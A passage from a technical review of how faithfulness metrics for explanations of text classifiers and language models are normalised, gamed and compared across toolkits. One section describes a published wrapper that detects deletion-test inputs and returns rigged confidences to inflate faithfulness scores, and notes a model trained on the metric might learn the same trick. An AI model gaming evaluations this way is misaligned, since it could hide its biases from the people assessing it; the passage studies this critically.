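Normalising usually changed the order of the models more than the order of the techniques. Edin and colleagues wrote that this held on every dataset, but sufficiency on SNLI is an exception. On the three sentiment datasets, fewer than 7% of model pairs changed places on comprehensiveness, compared with 14% to 29% on sufficiency. On AG, about 38% changed places on comprehensiveness, though few models were available for that dataset.

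The changes were larger on short texts. On the short Yelp reviews, normalising raised comprehensiveness from 0.51 to 0.84 for one combination of model and technique and from 0.61 to 0.69 for another, which reversed their ranking.

The stable order of the techniques is unsurprising. For a single text and model, normalising subtracts the same number from every technique's score and divides by the same positive number, so it can't change their order. The order can change only when the tester averages over texts, because normalising gives more weight to texts whose limits are close together. Edin and colleagues consider the extra computation unnecessary for ranking techniques on one model, although they don't rule out exceptions.

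They found 11 studies at leading conferences that had compared unnormalised scores across models, and suggested that the conclusions may need checking. In one of these studies, by Hase and colleagues, scores changed after Counterfactual Training. Some of that change could have occurred because the training altered the limits of the model's possible scores. The same question arises for *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which uses AOPC-based scores to study how removing attention layers from a language model affects faithfulness. Each pruned version is a different model, and its limits may differ from the original's.

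### Scaling by the empty input

Carton and colleagues had proposed a cheaper correction in 2020. They divide by what they call the null difference, the fall in the predicted class's probability when the model receives an empty text. In the notation used earlier, with m for that probability and r for the rationale:

scaled comprehensiveness = [m(x) − m(x without r)] / [m(x) − m(empty)]

scaled sufficiency = 1 − [m(x) − m(r only)] / [m(x) − m(empty)]

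Higher is better for both, and Carton and colleagues clip results to the range 0 to 1. Without clipping, scaled sufficiency equals ICE's retention.

This scaling needs only one more model run, and it corrects for the answer a model gives by default. After scaling, the empty rationales for Wikipedia comments without a personal attack no longer looked sufficient. On FEVER, a large gap in comprehensiveness between the two labels disappeared, which suggests that the model's bias towards one label had caused it.

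But the cut-off can hide real differences. In the running example, the null difference is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. Dividing by it raises Explanation A's comprehensiveness from 0.60 to 1.50 and Explanation B's from 0.70 to 1.75, and the cut-off then reduces both to 1. Carton and colleagues assumed that removing a rationale should not affect the prediction much more than removing the whole text. That assumption fails here because "slow start" remains and pushes the model towards "negative".

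Scaling by the empty input also leaves the scores of f₁ and f₂ at 0.75 and 0.90, because both outputs fall from 1.0 to 0 when all the inputs are removed. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) then divides the scaled scores by those of random explanations. Random orders average 0.625 for both f₁ and f₂, so the ratios would still differ, at 1.20 and 1.44, although both explanations are perfect.

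### What normalising can't repair

Normalized AOPC puts models on the same scale, but the limits of that scale are still deletion scores. Finding them means running the model on thousands of text fragments, so a model that reacts erratically to damaged text can have extreme limits that no sensible explanation would reach. The limits also depend on the perturbation operator.

This makes the remaining differences between models hard to interpret. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best technique had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on film reviews and 0.44 for the equivalent RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's way of processing text fits the techniques' assumptions less well. The search may also have found odd fragments that raised RoBERTa's upper limit.

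Interactions between words cause trouble even without odd fragments. Edin and colleagues describe two more small models whose inputs work in pairs. The first pair is worth 0.7 and the second 0.3. In f₃, either member of a pair is enough to earn its value, as with "superb, magnificent". In f₄, both members have to be present. Shapley values divide each pair's value equally in both models, giving 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15. These are the resulting scores:

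| Model | Limits | Normalised comprehensiveness (1 is best) | Normalised sufficiency (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₃, either member is enough | 0.325 to 0.600 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| f₄, both members are needed | 0.650 to 0.925 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

The explanation is equally reasonable for both models, but its normalised scores differ. It would get the maximum comprehensiveness score on f₄ only if it ranked a member of the 0.3 pair above a member of the 0.7 pair, so that the first two deletions broke both pairs. That ranking would score worse on sufficiency, so no explanation of f₄ can be the best on both measures.

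Normalising can also magnify trivial differences. If the limits for a text are 0.30 and 0.32, a difference of 0.01 in AOPC becomes a difference of 0.5. A one-word text has only one order of deletion, so its limits are equal and the formula divides by zero.

### Searching for the best score

Edin and colleagues adapted their search from *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022), which had used it to produce explanations. Zhou and Shah asked why, if comprehensiveness and sufficiency really measure the quality of an explanation, anyone would use LIME instead of searching directly for the ranking with the best scores. They tried this search on a RoBERTa classifier of short film-review sentences.

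| Technique | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Shapley values | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Plain gradients | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

A measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law), so the search might find rankings that exploit the metric or the model's reactions to odd fragments of text. Zhou and Shah reported that their tests largely dispelled this worry. The explanations did well on average on other metrics and on tests with a known answer, and they found no strong evidence that the explanations exploited the model. The tests with a known answer are the better evidence, since the other metrics also delete words from the same model's input and could share the same faults.

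Zhou and Shah also point out that for any technique, someone can invent a metric that ranks it first, such as closeness to that technique's own output. A high score is therefore only meaningful to the extent that there are good reasons for choosing the metric. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) mentions DeepFaith, a framework that trains an explanation technique on ten metrics together. Combining metrics should make it harder to exploit the quirks of any one, but would not remove a weakness that most of them share.

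### Changing the model instead

Zhou and Shah kept the model fixed and changed the explanations in their experiments. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024) instead kept the explanations nearly the same and changed how the model responded to the test.

Their method relies on how easy it is to recognise the inputs that a deletion test uses. The tester gives the model the full text, the explanation alone, and the text without the explanation. Hsia and colleagues put a wrapper around the original model that works as follows:

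1. A second BERT network, the case detector, learns to tell the three kinds of input apart, and which label the fragments came from. Its training data are ordinary texts and the fragments that the explanation technique produces from them.
2. If the detector recognises a full text, the wrapper passes it to the original model and returns the usual answer.
3. If it recognises an explanation for "positive", the wrapper returns "positive" with a confidence of 1.
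4. If it recognises a text from which an explanation for "positive" is missing, the wrapper returns "positive" with a confidence of 0.

In their example, a model gives "I like this movie. The acting is great." a 0.7 probability of being positive. The explanation is "like", "acting", "is" and "great". Without those words the probability is 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper lowers the 0.4 to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the highest possible value for this text. Given only the explanation, the original model returns 0.8 and the wrapper returns 1.0, so sufficiency improves from −0.1 to −0.3.

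Hsia and colleagues tested the wrapper on five of ERASER's seven datasets, using the top 10% of tokens as the explanation. They reversed the sign of sufficiency, but this table uses the usual definition, in which lower is better.

| Dataset and technique | Comprehensiveness: original | Comprehensiveness: wrapped | Sufficiency: original | Sufficiency: wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
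| Film reviews, integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Film reviews, LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| BoolQ, attention | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.01 | −0.16 |
| BoolQ, integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 0.09 | 0.73 | −0.08 | −0.26 |
| BoolQ, random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

With the wrapper, comprehensiveness rose sharply everywhere. On MultiRC, LIME's score rose from 0.31 to 0.77. On BoolQ, random words scored far higher with the wrapper than any real technique did without it, even though the model did poorly on the task, with an F1 of 58.4.

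Sufficiency barely improved on film reviews, because the explanations alone already preserved most of the model's confidence. Hsia and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.05, but nearly all of it comes from their row for random words. That row is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the BoolQ row and conflicts with the confidence values they report elsewhere. For the other three techniques, sufficiency improved by less than 0.01 on average.

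The model's F1 on full texts was unchanged for film reviews and BoolQ, and fell by at most 1.5 points for MultiRC and FEVER. Because the detector recognised 99% of full texts, Hsia and colleagues infer that the explanations also stayed the same in most cases. This inference is convincing for random words and for attention, which needs only the full text. It is less certain for LIME, which runs the model on texts with words missing, because some of those texts could set off the detector.

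Normalising might not expose the wrapper. If the wrapper returns a confidence of 0 for the fragments from one ranking and responds normally to others, that ranking's raw score will be close to the upper limit and its normalised score will be close to 1.

Hsia and colleagues also inflated scores on EVAL-X, a measure designed to avoid the problem of unfamiliar fragments. EVAL-X trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked texts and tests whether it can recover the right label from the explanation alone. The researchers took the model's predicted label and highlighted the words in the text that were most typical of that label in the training data. These explanations use only the model's answer, so they can't show how the model reached it. Yet with ten highlighted words, the evaluator was 83.7% accurate, and with 100 it almost matched the original model's 92.5%. Explanations of one or five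 words did much worse and would have failed the test.

### Metrics as targets

The wrapper is a deliberate trick, but a model trained to improve its comprehensiveness score could learn similar behaviour without a separate detector. The easiest way to score well may be to lose confidence whenever a text looks incomplete. Hsia and colleagues didn't test this, but the possibility is a reason to be cautious about Atanasova's approach of training on diagnostic properties.

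A competition has the same weakness if entrants submit their own models. They could raise their scores by changing how a model responds to fragments. In the worst case, Hsia and colleagues warn, a developer could hide a model's biases behind excellent faithfulness scores. Organisers can prevent this by supplying a fixed model and accepting only explanations, although entrants could still search for the word rankings that score highest.

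The results don't undermine comparisons between techniques on one fixed model that nobody has trained to score well on the metric. If LIME has higher comprehensiveness than attention on such a model, the difference isn't due to a wrapper. The earlier doubts about damaged inputs and about metrics that favour similar techniques still apply.

Hsia and colleagues concluded that the metrics are unsuitable as benchmarks, because optimising for a good benchmark should lead to real progress. They don't regard such optimisation as cheating, since benchmarks are meant to encourage it. They also don't think the search for better measures is hopeless, because early technical definitions are often tentative. Their example is privacy research, which went through many proposals before settling on differential privacy, a strict mathematical limit on how much a published result may reveal about any one person.

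## Do the metrics work for generative models and written explanations?

DeYoung and colleagues designed comprehensiveness and sufficiency for classifiers, which return one probability for each class. A generative model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Its response to "slow start but a superb finish" could be the word "Positive" or a whole paragraph about the film, so a tester has to decide which part of the output to score.

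### From one word to a paragraph

The easiest solution is to make the generative model behave like a classifier. *Grad-ELLM* (Huang and Chan, 2026) instructed models to respond to film reviews with only "Positive" or "Negative", and scored that word. This makes the prompt part of the experiment. Llama's prompt also had to include the marker that opens the model's turn, because the response might otherwise not have begun with the label.

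Even with a good prompt, a generative model can give probability to words other than the allowed labels, which a classifier can't do. When the tester removes "superb", some probability may move from "Positive" to "positive" or "The" instead of to "Negative". Comprehensiveness would count all of that shift as lost confidence, although "positive" is the same answer. Comparing only the probabilities of the allowed labels would avoid this.

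For a longer answer, the tester can hold the original answer fixed and calculate its probability given the shortened input. This probability is the product of the token probabilities, so it depends heavily on the answer's length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a four-token answer has a probability of 0.66 and a 40-token answer has a probability of 0.015. Averaging over tokens removes the effect of length, but it gives equal weight to tokens that hardly depend on the input. After "born in New", the next token will probably be "York" whatever the tester has deleted from the prompt. For open-ended answers, Huang and Chan averaged over every fifth token, which saves computation but doesn't solve this problem.

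*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deletes whole sentences and tracks the probability of the generated text. A smaller area under the resulting curve is better. On Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with eight billion parameters, the paper's technique beat the alternative in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. But these comparisons are far from independent, because they combine five underlying techniques, two models, two datasets and two deletion-based metrics.

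Users of closed models have fewer options. They can't compute gradients or inspect attention weights, and the companies that run the models often withhold token probabilities too. If the service returns only text, the tester has to compare one text with another. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) does this by running the model again on part of the input and comparing the new text with a target sentence from the original output. A second network scores whether the new text implies the target sentence or contradicts it:

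score = exp(implies) / [exp(implies) + exp(contradicts)]

Sufficiency is this score when the model receives only the selected part of the input, and comprehensiveness is the score when the model receives everything else. Lower comprehensiveness is therefore better, the reverse of the usual definition.

The formula leaves out the second network's value for "neutral", which is risky. Suppose the network gives −1 to "implies", −3 to "contradicts" and 5 to "neutral". By these values, the new text almost certainly neither implies nor contradicts the target sentence, yet the score is 0.88. Another problem is that a model can write a plausible biography of someone from memory, without the sentences that the tester removed. The results also depend on how the texts are compared. When the paper measured similarity of meaning instead, string matching and a version of LIME had larger gaps between the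 two scores because of shared words.

Models trained only to predict the next token, which Palikhe and colleagues contrast with BERT, also have no natural way to represent a missing word. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a prompt that warns the model that words in a paragraph may be replaced by "[REDACTED]" and allows it to answer "unknown". The model can then respond sensibly to gaps, but the score depends on how readily it answers "unknown". A very cautious model might give that answer after any deletion, which would make every explanation look comprehensive.

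### Explanations that keep more of the text

Huang and Chan found a further problem in a version of the soft metrics that Zhao and Shan had proposed for language models in 2024. As in Zhao and Aletras's metrics, a word's saliency score sets its chance of surviving the sufficiency test, but here the whole embedding either survives or becomes zero. The output is the full list of next-token probabilities, and D is the Hellinger distance between the original list and the new one, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap):

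soft sufficiency = max(0, D(all erased) − D(kept words)) / D(all erased)

soft comprehensiveness = D(salient words erased) / D(all erased)

Higher is better for both, but the average score determines how much text the model receives. Suppose one technique gives the six words of the running example scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, and another gives the squares of those numbers. Both rank the words identically, but the first keeps 3.6 words on average and the second keeps 2.4. The first will usually get better sufficiency only because the model receives more of the sentence.

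To correct this, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

[sum of (score of word i)^α] / number of words = π

With π = 0.4, α is 2 for the first technique and 1 for the second, and their scores become identical. The correction never changes the ranking of the words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. The correction cannot change a score of exactly zero, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Explanation A gives zero to three of its six words, so no value of α can keep more than half of the sentence on average.

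The table shows soft sufficiency for Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters on long film reviews. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own technique, combines gradients with attention. Value Zeroing erases one token at a time and measures how the model's internal representations change. The columns use different scales, so only the order within each column is meaningful.

| Technique | Words kept | Raw | Normalised | Normalised, attention frozen |
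|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.572 | 0.644 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.557 | 0.582 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.412 | 0.629 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.420 | 0.624 |
| InputXGradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.384 | 0.632 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.526 | 0.649 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.398 | 0.645 |

The raw scores correlate fairly closely with the number of words kept. Normalising moved attention from sixth place in the table to third, but random scores stayed second. Averaged over five datasets, random scores also beat all seven established techniques on both normalised measures for Llama, and on comprehensiveness for Mistral, a model of similar size. Random scores beat Grad-ELLM too on comprehensiveness for Mistral, by 0.548 to 0.491.

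Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral may spread its reliance over more of the text, so that scattered deletions do more damage. They also write that random scores perform poorly under their metrics, as proof that the metrics don't simply reward evenly spread scores. Their main results contradict the claim about random scores. In ordinary tests that delete or add words in order of importance, however, random scores came last or second to last for both models. The difference suggests that the soft metrics still favour evenly spread scores after normalising.

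When the program erases some words, the model's attention can shift among the remaining ones. For the column with frozen attention, Huang and Chan repeated the test using the attention weights from the original text, so that only the erased content could affect the output. Random scores then had the worst average sufficiency for both models. Grad-ELLM, which had led on three of the four averages, fell to seventh of nine on those three and came first on the fourth. Much of the effect in the ordinary test may therefore come from disrupted attention rather than the loss of particular words. But freezing attention puts the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, so it isn't a neutral correction.

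Results on a 70-billion-parameter Llama differed again. Random scores came last on sufficiency but beat three of the seven real techniques on comprehensiveness. Attention, which had done badly on the smaller Llama, had the best average sufficiency.

Two details of the study make the averages less reliable. On BoolQ, normalised comprehensiveness for Llama reached 2.46, meaning that erasing some of the words changed the output more than erasing all of them. The model's answer to an empty input was probably close to its original answer for some passages, and dividing by such a small difference inflates the average. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model by picking what scored best under the same metrics. This favours Grad-ELLM in comparisons with techniques that were not tuned this way.

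### Adding a word and checking for it

Free-text explanations, which are written in sentences, don't score each input word, so word-deletion measures have no basis for choosing which words to delete. A model might explain its prediction for "slow start but a superb finish" by writing "the ending is excellent", which shares no words with the input. Researchers have found several ways to test such explanations by changing words in the input.

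Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, add words to the input instead of removing them. If the addition changes the prediction, the new explanation should mention at least one of the added words. In one example, the input is a pair of sentences. The first describes a man in a black suit and the second is "A tall person in a suit". The model labelled the pair neutral. After an editing program added "blue" before "suit", the model labelled it a contradiction but gave the explanation "A man is not a tall person". This explanation counts as unfaithful because it doesn't mention "blue".

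The editing program is a network that learned to fill gaps of one to three tokens to fit a given label. During the test, it receives a label the model did not predict and tries four candidates at each of four random positions. The researchers also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. They tested both kinds of insertion on four set-ups of T5-base, a small model that predates current chatbots. The ranges cover all four set-ups, with the two kinds of insertion combined.

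| Task | Prediction changed | Added words missing from the explanation, among changed cases | Same, among all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| Common-sense questions (CoS-E) | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| Which sentence defies common sense (ComVE) | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

The last column gives the share of texts for which the search found at least one failure, so trying more words would raise it. It is not the share of explanations that are unfaithful, and Atanasova and colleagues caution against treating it as an overall estimate.

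They also acknowledge that an added word can work indirectly. "Blue" might have made the model give more weight to "tall", in which case the explanation would be partly right. Some insertions also produced odd questions, such as "Where outside can books be read?" A manual check of 800 cases found no explanations that paraphrased the added words, so simple word matching was adequate for these models, though it might not be for newer ones that paraphrase more freely. An explanation can also pass the test just by repeating the whole input, which always contains the added word.

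The same paper adapts sufficiency to written explanations by turning the explanation into a new input and checking whether the prediction stays the same. The conversion needs rules for each task. On e-SNLI the rules worked for only 39% to 45% of texts, and 17% to 24% of those explanations failed the check. On ComVE, where every explanation could serve as an input, 23% to 40% failed.

### Comparing the answer with the explanation

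CC-SHAP tests a written explanation without changing its content or adding anything to the input. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, start from the idea that the input words behind an answer should also be the ones behind its explanation. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate each input token's Shapley value for the answer.
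2. Divide each value by the sum of all the absolute values, which keeps its sign.
3. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the results for each input token.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the two lists. It is 1 if the proportions match exactly and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose the words' contributions to the answer "positive" are Explanation A's scores (0.5 for "superb", 0.3 for "finish" and 0.1 for "but"), and their contributions to the written explanation are Explanation B's, which swap the scores for "finish" and "but". CC-SHAP is then 0.31 / 0.35 = 0.89, which is high even though the second-largest contribution to the written explanation comes from "but" instead of "finish".

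Computing Shapley values also requires masking many subsets of the input, so CC-SHAP has the usual problem with damaged text. Parcalabescu and Frank sample 2p + 1 subsets for an input of p tokens. For 27 tokens, about the length of an e-SNLI pair, they sample 55 of roughly 134 million possible subsets. Even with this sampling, the measure takes about four minutes per example.

They ran CC-SHAP and eight existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples for each. The models were versions of Llama 2, Mistral, Falcon and GPT-2, all from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the disagreement between the tests remains more relevant. The table gives the percentage of e-SNLI explanations that passed six of the tests. The last four tests alter reasoning that the model wrote before answering.

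| Test | An explanation passes if | Llama 2 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding words | the answer stays the same or the explanation mentions them | 65% | 58% |
| Suggesting an answer | the answer stays the same or the reasoning mentions the suggestion | 1% | 100% |
| Cutting the reasoning short | the answer changes | 53% | 0% |
| Replacing it with dots | the answer changes | 57% | 0% |
| Adding mistakes | the answer changes | 58% | 0% |
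| Rewording it | the answer stays the same | 47% | 100% |

GPT-2 scores 0% or 100% on five of the tests because its answer hardly ever changes, so these scores reflect how each test treats an unchanged answer. Many of the models were also about as accurate as guessing. Llama 2 7B was 32% accurate when it reasoned before answering, while guessing would give 33%. A model with low confidence in its answer may change it after any disturbance.

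CC-SHAP scores for explanations given after the answer ranged from −0.11 to 0.18 on e-SNLI, close to zero, the average for two unrelated lists. Llama 2 and Mistral scored higher after training as chatbots, but the larger Falcon model scored lower. The scores may be low because the models relied on different input words for the answer and the explanation, or because about 55 samples are too few for accurate Shapley values. Parcalabescu and Frank found no clear relation between model size and consistency.

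They count it as a strength that CC-SHAP varied little between runs, even when the model wrote different explanations, because the input contributions stayed almost the same. But this could equally be a weakness, since a measure that barely responds to an explanation's content will have trouble telling a true explanation from a false one. The underlying idea that an answer and its explanation should rely on the same input words is also debatable. An explanation may need words that the answer doesn't, for example to say why another label would be wrong.

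### Words the model names itself

A tester can also ask the model which words mattered and then remove them. In the running example, the model might answer "positive" and name "superb" and "finish". The tester then sends it "slow start but a [REDACTED] [REDACTED]", ideally in a new conversation where the first answer isn't visible. If the model still answers "positive", the words it named were apparently not needed.

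Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, applied checks of this kind to three types of explanation that models give of their own answers. A follow-up, *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), describes the types as follows:

- **Attribution:** the model lists the important words.
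- **Redaction:** the model rewrites the input with the important words blanked out.
- **Counterfactual:** the model rewrites the input so that it should get a different label, and the tester checks whether it does.

No type of self-explanation was the most faithful for every model. For sentiment classification, counterfactuals were the most faithful for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redaction for Falcon 40B. The ranking also changed with the task, and Madsen, Chandar and Reddy concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general. Those models are now old, but the result is a reason to test each model and task separately.

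The check needs only the model's text output, so it works on closed models. But it is easy to pass, because a model that names every word in a review will usually change its answer once they are all removed. The tester should therefore compare the effect of removing the named words with that of removing random sets of the same size, as ICE does for saliency scores. The check can also wrongly fail an explanation that names only some of the redundant evidence, because the remaining evidence can keep the answer the same.

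Counterfactuals have a different weakness. Changing "superb" to "dreadful" in the running example would probably make the model answer "negative". This would show that the model can predict its own response to a new sentence, but not that "superb" was the reason for its original answer, since many other changes would have worked too.

### Self-consistency or faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests, including their own, measures faithfulness. They say the tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with one another. They consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because a model could produce its answer by one internal process and its explanation by another, and the two might still agree. They also doubt that anyone can judge faithfulness without examining the model's internals.

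This objection is stronger for some explanations than for others. If the only claim in an explanation is that the answer depended on "superb", removing the word tests that claim directly, however the model produced the explanation. Comprehensiveness does the same for a saliency score. An explanation such as "the praise at the end outweighs the criticism at the start" also includes a claim about how the model weighed the evidence, which a single deletion can't confirm.

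It is also doubtful that an explanation must pass these tests to be faithful. Atanasova and colleagues accept that an explanation can leave out an added word and still be faithful about other factors. A failed test is therefore most informative when the explanation makes a precise claim, such as listing the decisive words, and the model's behaviour contradicts it.

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs argue that written reasoning fails their agreement condition because the text is not coupled to the model's computation. That seems too strong for reasoning written before the answer, because that reasoning is part of the input when the model produces its answer. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed Llama 2 7B's answer on 57% of the e-SNLI pairs, although some of those changes may only reflect the model's uncertainty. Even so, the reasoning can affect the answer without completely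 or accurately describing how the model reached it.

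## Why has no evaluation standard been adopted?

ERASER is the closest thing to a standard for judging explanations of text classifiers. Sarpong and Commey (2026) call it the standard evaluation for text in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of techniques that divide a prediction among its inputs. But DeYoung and colleagues, who created ERASER, didn't mean its metrics to be final. They were inspired by GLUE, a set of language tasks that many researchers had adopted as a shared test, and hoped ERASER would help others design standard metrics for explanations. They called their leaderboard a "results board" because they didn't want to privilege any one metric, and they released the test data publicly partly because they didn't consider the choice of metrics settled.

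Later researchers have adopted the names of ERASER's metrics more consistently than the settings, as the software for computing them illustrates.

### Three toolkits

*ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022) is a library for explaining and scoring Transformer classifiers. *Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2023) has more than 30 metrics, mainly for image classifiers. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is for text and has eight explanation techniques and nine metrics.

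| | ferret | Quantus | EvalxNLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, correlation with single deletions | Nine metrics when the 2023 paper appeared | Soft comprehensiveness, soft sufficiency, and two measures of how performance falls as top words disappear |
| Agreement with people | Token IOU, token F1, AUPRC | Six metrics for whether scores fall in the right region | IOU F1, token F1, AUPRC |
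| Other qualities | None | Robustness, complexity, randomisation, axioms | Complexity, sparseness |

The toolkits ferret and EvalxNLP both work with text classifiers, but they share no faithfulness metric. Dhaini and colleagues left ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency out of EvalxNLP because earlier research had found that removing whole tokens gives inaccurate measurements, and they used Zhao and Aletras's soft versions instead. That is a reasonable improvement to attempt, but it means nobody can compare faithfulness scores from the two toolkits.

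Toolkits can also calculate different things under the same name. For comprehensiveness, ferret first discards every word with a negative score. It then removes the top 10% of words, the top 20%, and so on up to 100%, and averages the results. If a cut-off selects the same words as the one before, ferret's code leaves it out of the average. BEExAI, a more general toolkit, cites ERASER as its source for comprehensiveness but by default replaces 30% of the input with zeros. An example in the documentation of PyHealth, a healthcare library, uses ERASER's original five cut-offs.

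These rules give the following scores for the two explanations of "slow start but a superb finish":

| Rule | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| ERASER's average, rounding up | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| ferret's average | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BEExAI's 30%, rounding up | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The table assumes that all three delete the words, so the differences come only from the cut-offs and the averaging. B stays ahead, and its lead grows from 0.02 to 0.10. If a tester instead rounds 30% of six words down to one word, both explanations score 0.45.

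Measures of agreement with people have the same problem. Under ERASER's IOU F1, B scored 0 against the annotator who marked "superb" and "finish". Attanasio and colleagues instead average the plain token overlap. B and the annotator selected three different words in total and had one in common, so B gets 0.33.

### A filter that favours some techniques

Discarding words with negative scores seems sensible, since they count against the label. It also affects how much text each technique's explanation can include. Attanasio and colleagues demonstrated ferret on the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!", which a model had labelled positive with a probability of 0.92. These are their results, sorted by the number of negative scores among the seven tokens:

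| Technique | Negative scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Correlation with single deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| SHAP, based on Shapley values | 1 (rounds to zero) | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.14 |
| LIME | 4 | 0.01 | 0.53 | −0.33 |
| Gradient × input | 4 | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.81 |
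| Integrated gradients × input | 7 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Attanasio and colleagues concluded that SHAP was the most faithful. That may be right, but the two explanations with almost no negative scores had an advantage. At a cut-off of 100%, an explanation without negative scores selects the whole sentence, which reproduces the original prediction exactly and gives a sufficiency of 0. LIME's explanation never selects more than its three positive tokens.

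The comprehensiveness and sufficiency values in the last row are probably defaults. When an explanation has no positive scores, ferret's code returns 0 for comprehensiveness and 1 for sufficiency. A sufficiency of 1.00 can't be a measured value here, because a probability that starts at 0.92 can't fall by more than 0.92. The explanation in that row also had the best correlation with single deletions, the only one of the three metrics that uses negative scores.

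A researcher who reports "comprehensiveness, computed with ferret" relies on several decisions that readers may not know about, although the code is public and the paper describes the filter.

### Settings designed for photographs

Quantus covers more qualities than the text toolkits. Its six categories include faithfulness, robustness (whether an explanation stays stable under small changes to the input) and randomisation (whether scrambling the model's learned parameters changes the explanation). *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of models that combine text with other kinds of input, builds these categories into its own classification. Seth and Sankarapu's *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025), on explainable AI, lists the same six. Researchers therefore agree to some extent on which qualities to look for, but less on how to measure them.

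Quantus's default settings make little sense for text. Faithfulness Correlation, one of its metrics, repeatedly blanks out a random set of input features and checks whether sets with higher total saliency cause bigger changes in the output. By default, Quantus does this 100 times, replacing 224 features with black each time. That is a small sample of the tens of thousands of pixels in a photograph, but it is about 29% of an average ERASER film review and more features than a six-word sentence has. There is also no obvious word to use in place of black.

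Anyone who applies the metric to text must therefore choose at least two settings. Quantus' *Tutorial Metric Parameterisation Analysis* displays a warning that the result is likely to be sensitive to both settings and to the number of runs. Hedström and colleagues included such warnings deliberately, and wrote that practitioners knew how much results depend on a metric's settings but that the field had not publicly recognised it.

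### Reporting the choices

Two proposals from 2026 would leave researchers free to choose their metrics but make them disclose more. Sarpong and Commey's checklist has ten items in three groups:

- **The question:** the model and the exact output explained, what counts as a feature, and the baseline for comparison.
- **The method:** what it means for a feature to be absent, how the technique samples or integrates, which mathematical guarantees it has, and how much error and randomness the approximation adds.
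- **The evidence:** a check that the explanation depends on the model or data, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known ways the technique can fail in this setting.

Several of these items would help with text, because authors would have to state whether they explained a probability or the raw score behind it, and whether their saliency scores were signed, absolute or aggregated. That information might have explained why LIME and gradients ranked in the opposite order in ERASER and the 2020 diagnostic study.

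Sarpong and Commey recommend Quantus for the measurements but set no pass mark. One of their two sample reports explains a credit-risk model and gives an infidelity of 0.012. Infidelity measures how badly the saliency scores predict changes in the output, so lower is better, but the example doesn't show whether 0.012 is good. The report also falls short of the checklist's ninth item, because it includes only the infidelity and the item's full text requires at least one measure of faithfulness and at least one of stability. The item's title, however, has "or" instead of "and".

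Gipiškis and Kurasova, in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose a form for researchers to fill in when they introduce a new metric. They reviewed eleven surveys and found five recurring problems. Authors don't declare which quality a metric measures, don't specify where its results are valid, rarely test how stable it is, seldom discuss conflicts with other metrics, and often provide no code. The form has a field for each problem and one for "gaming risk", where authors explain how a technique could score well without being better.

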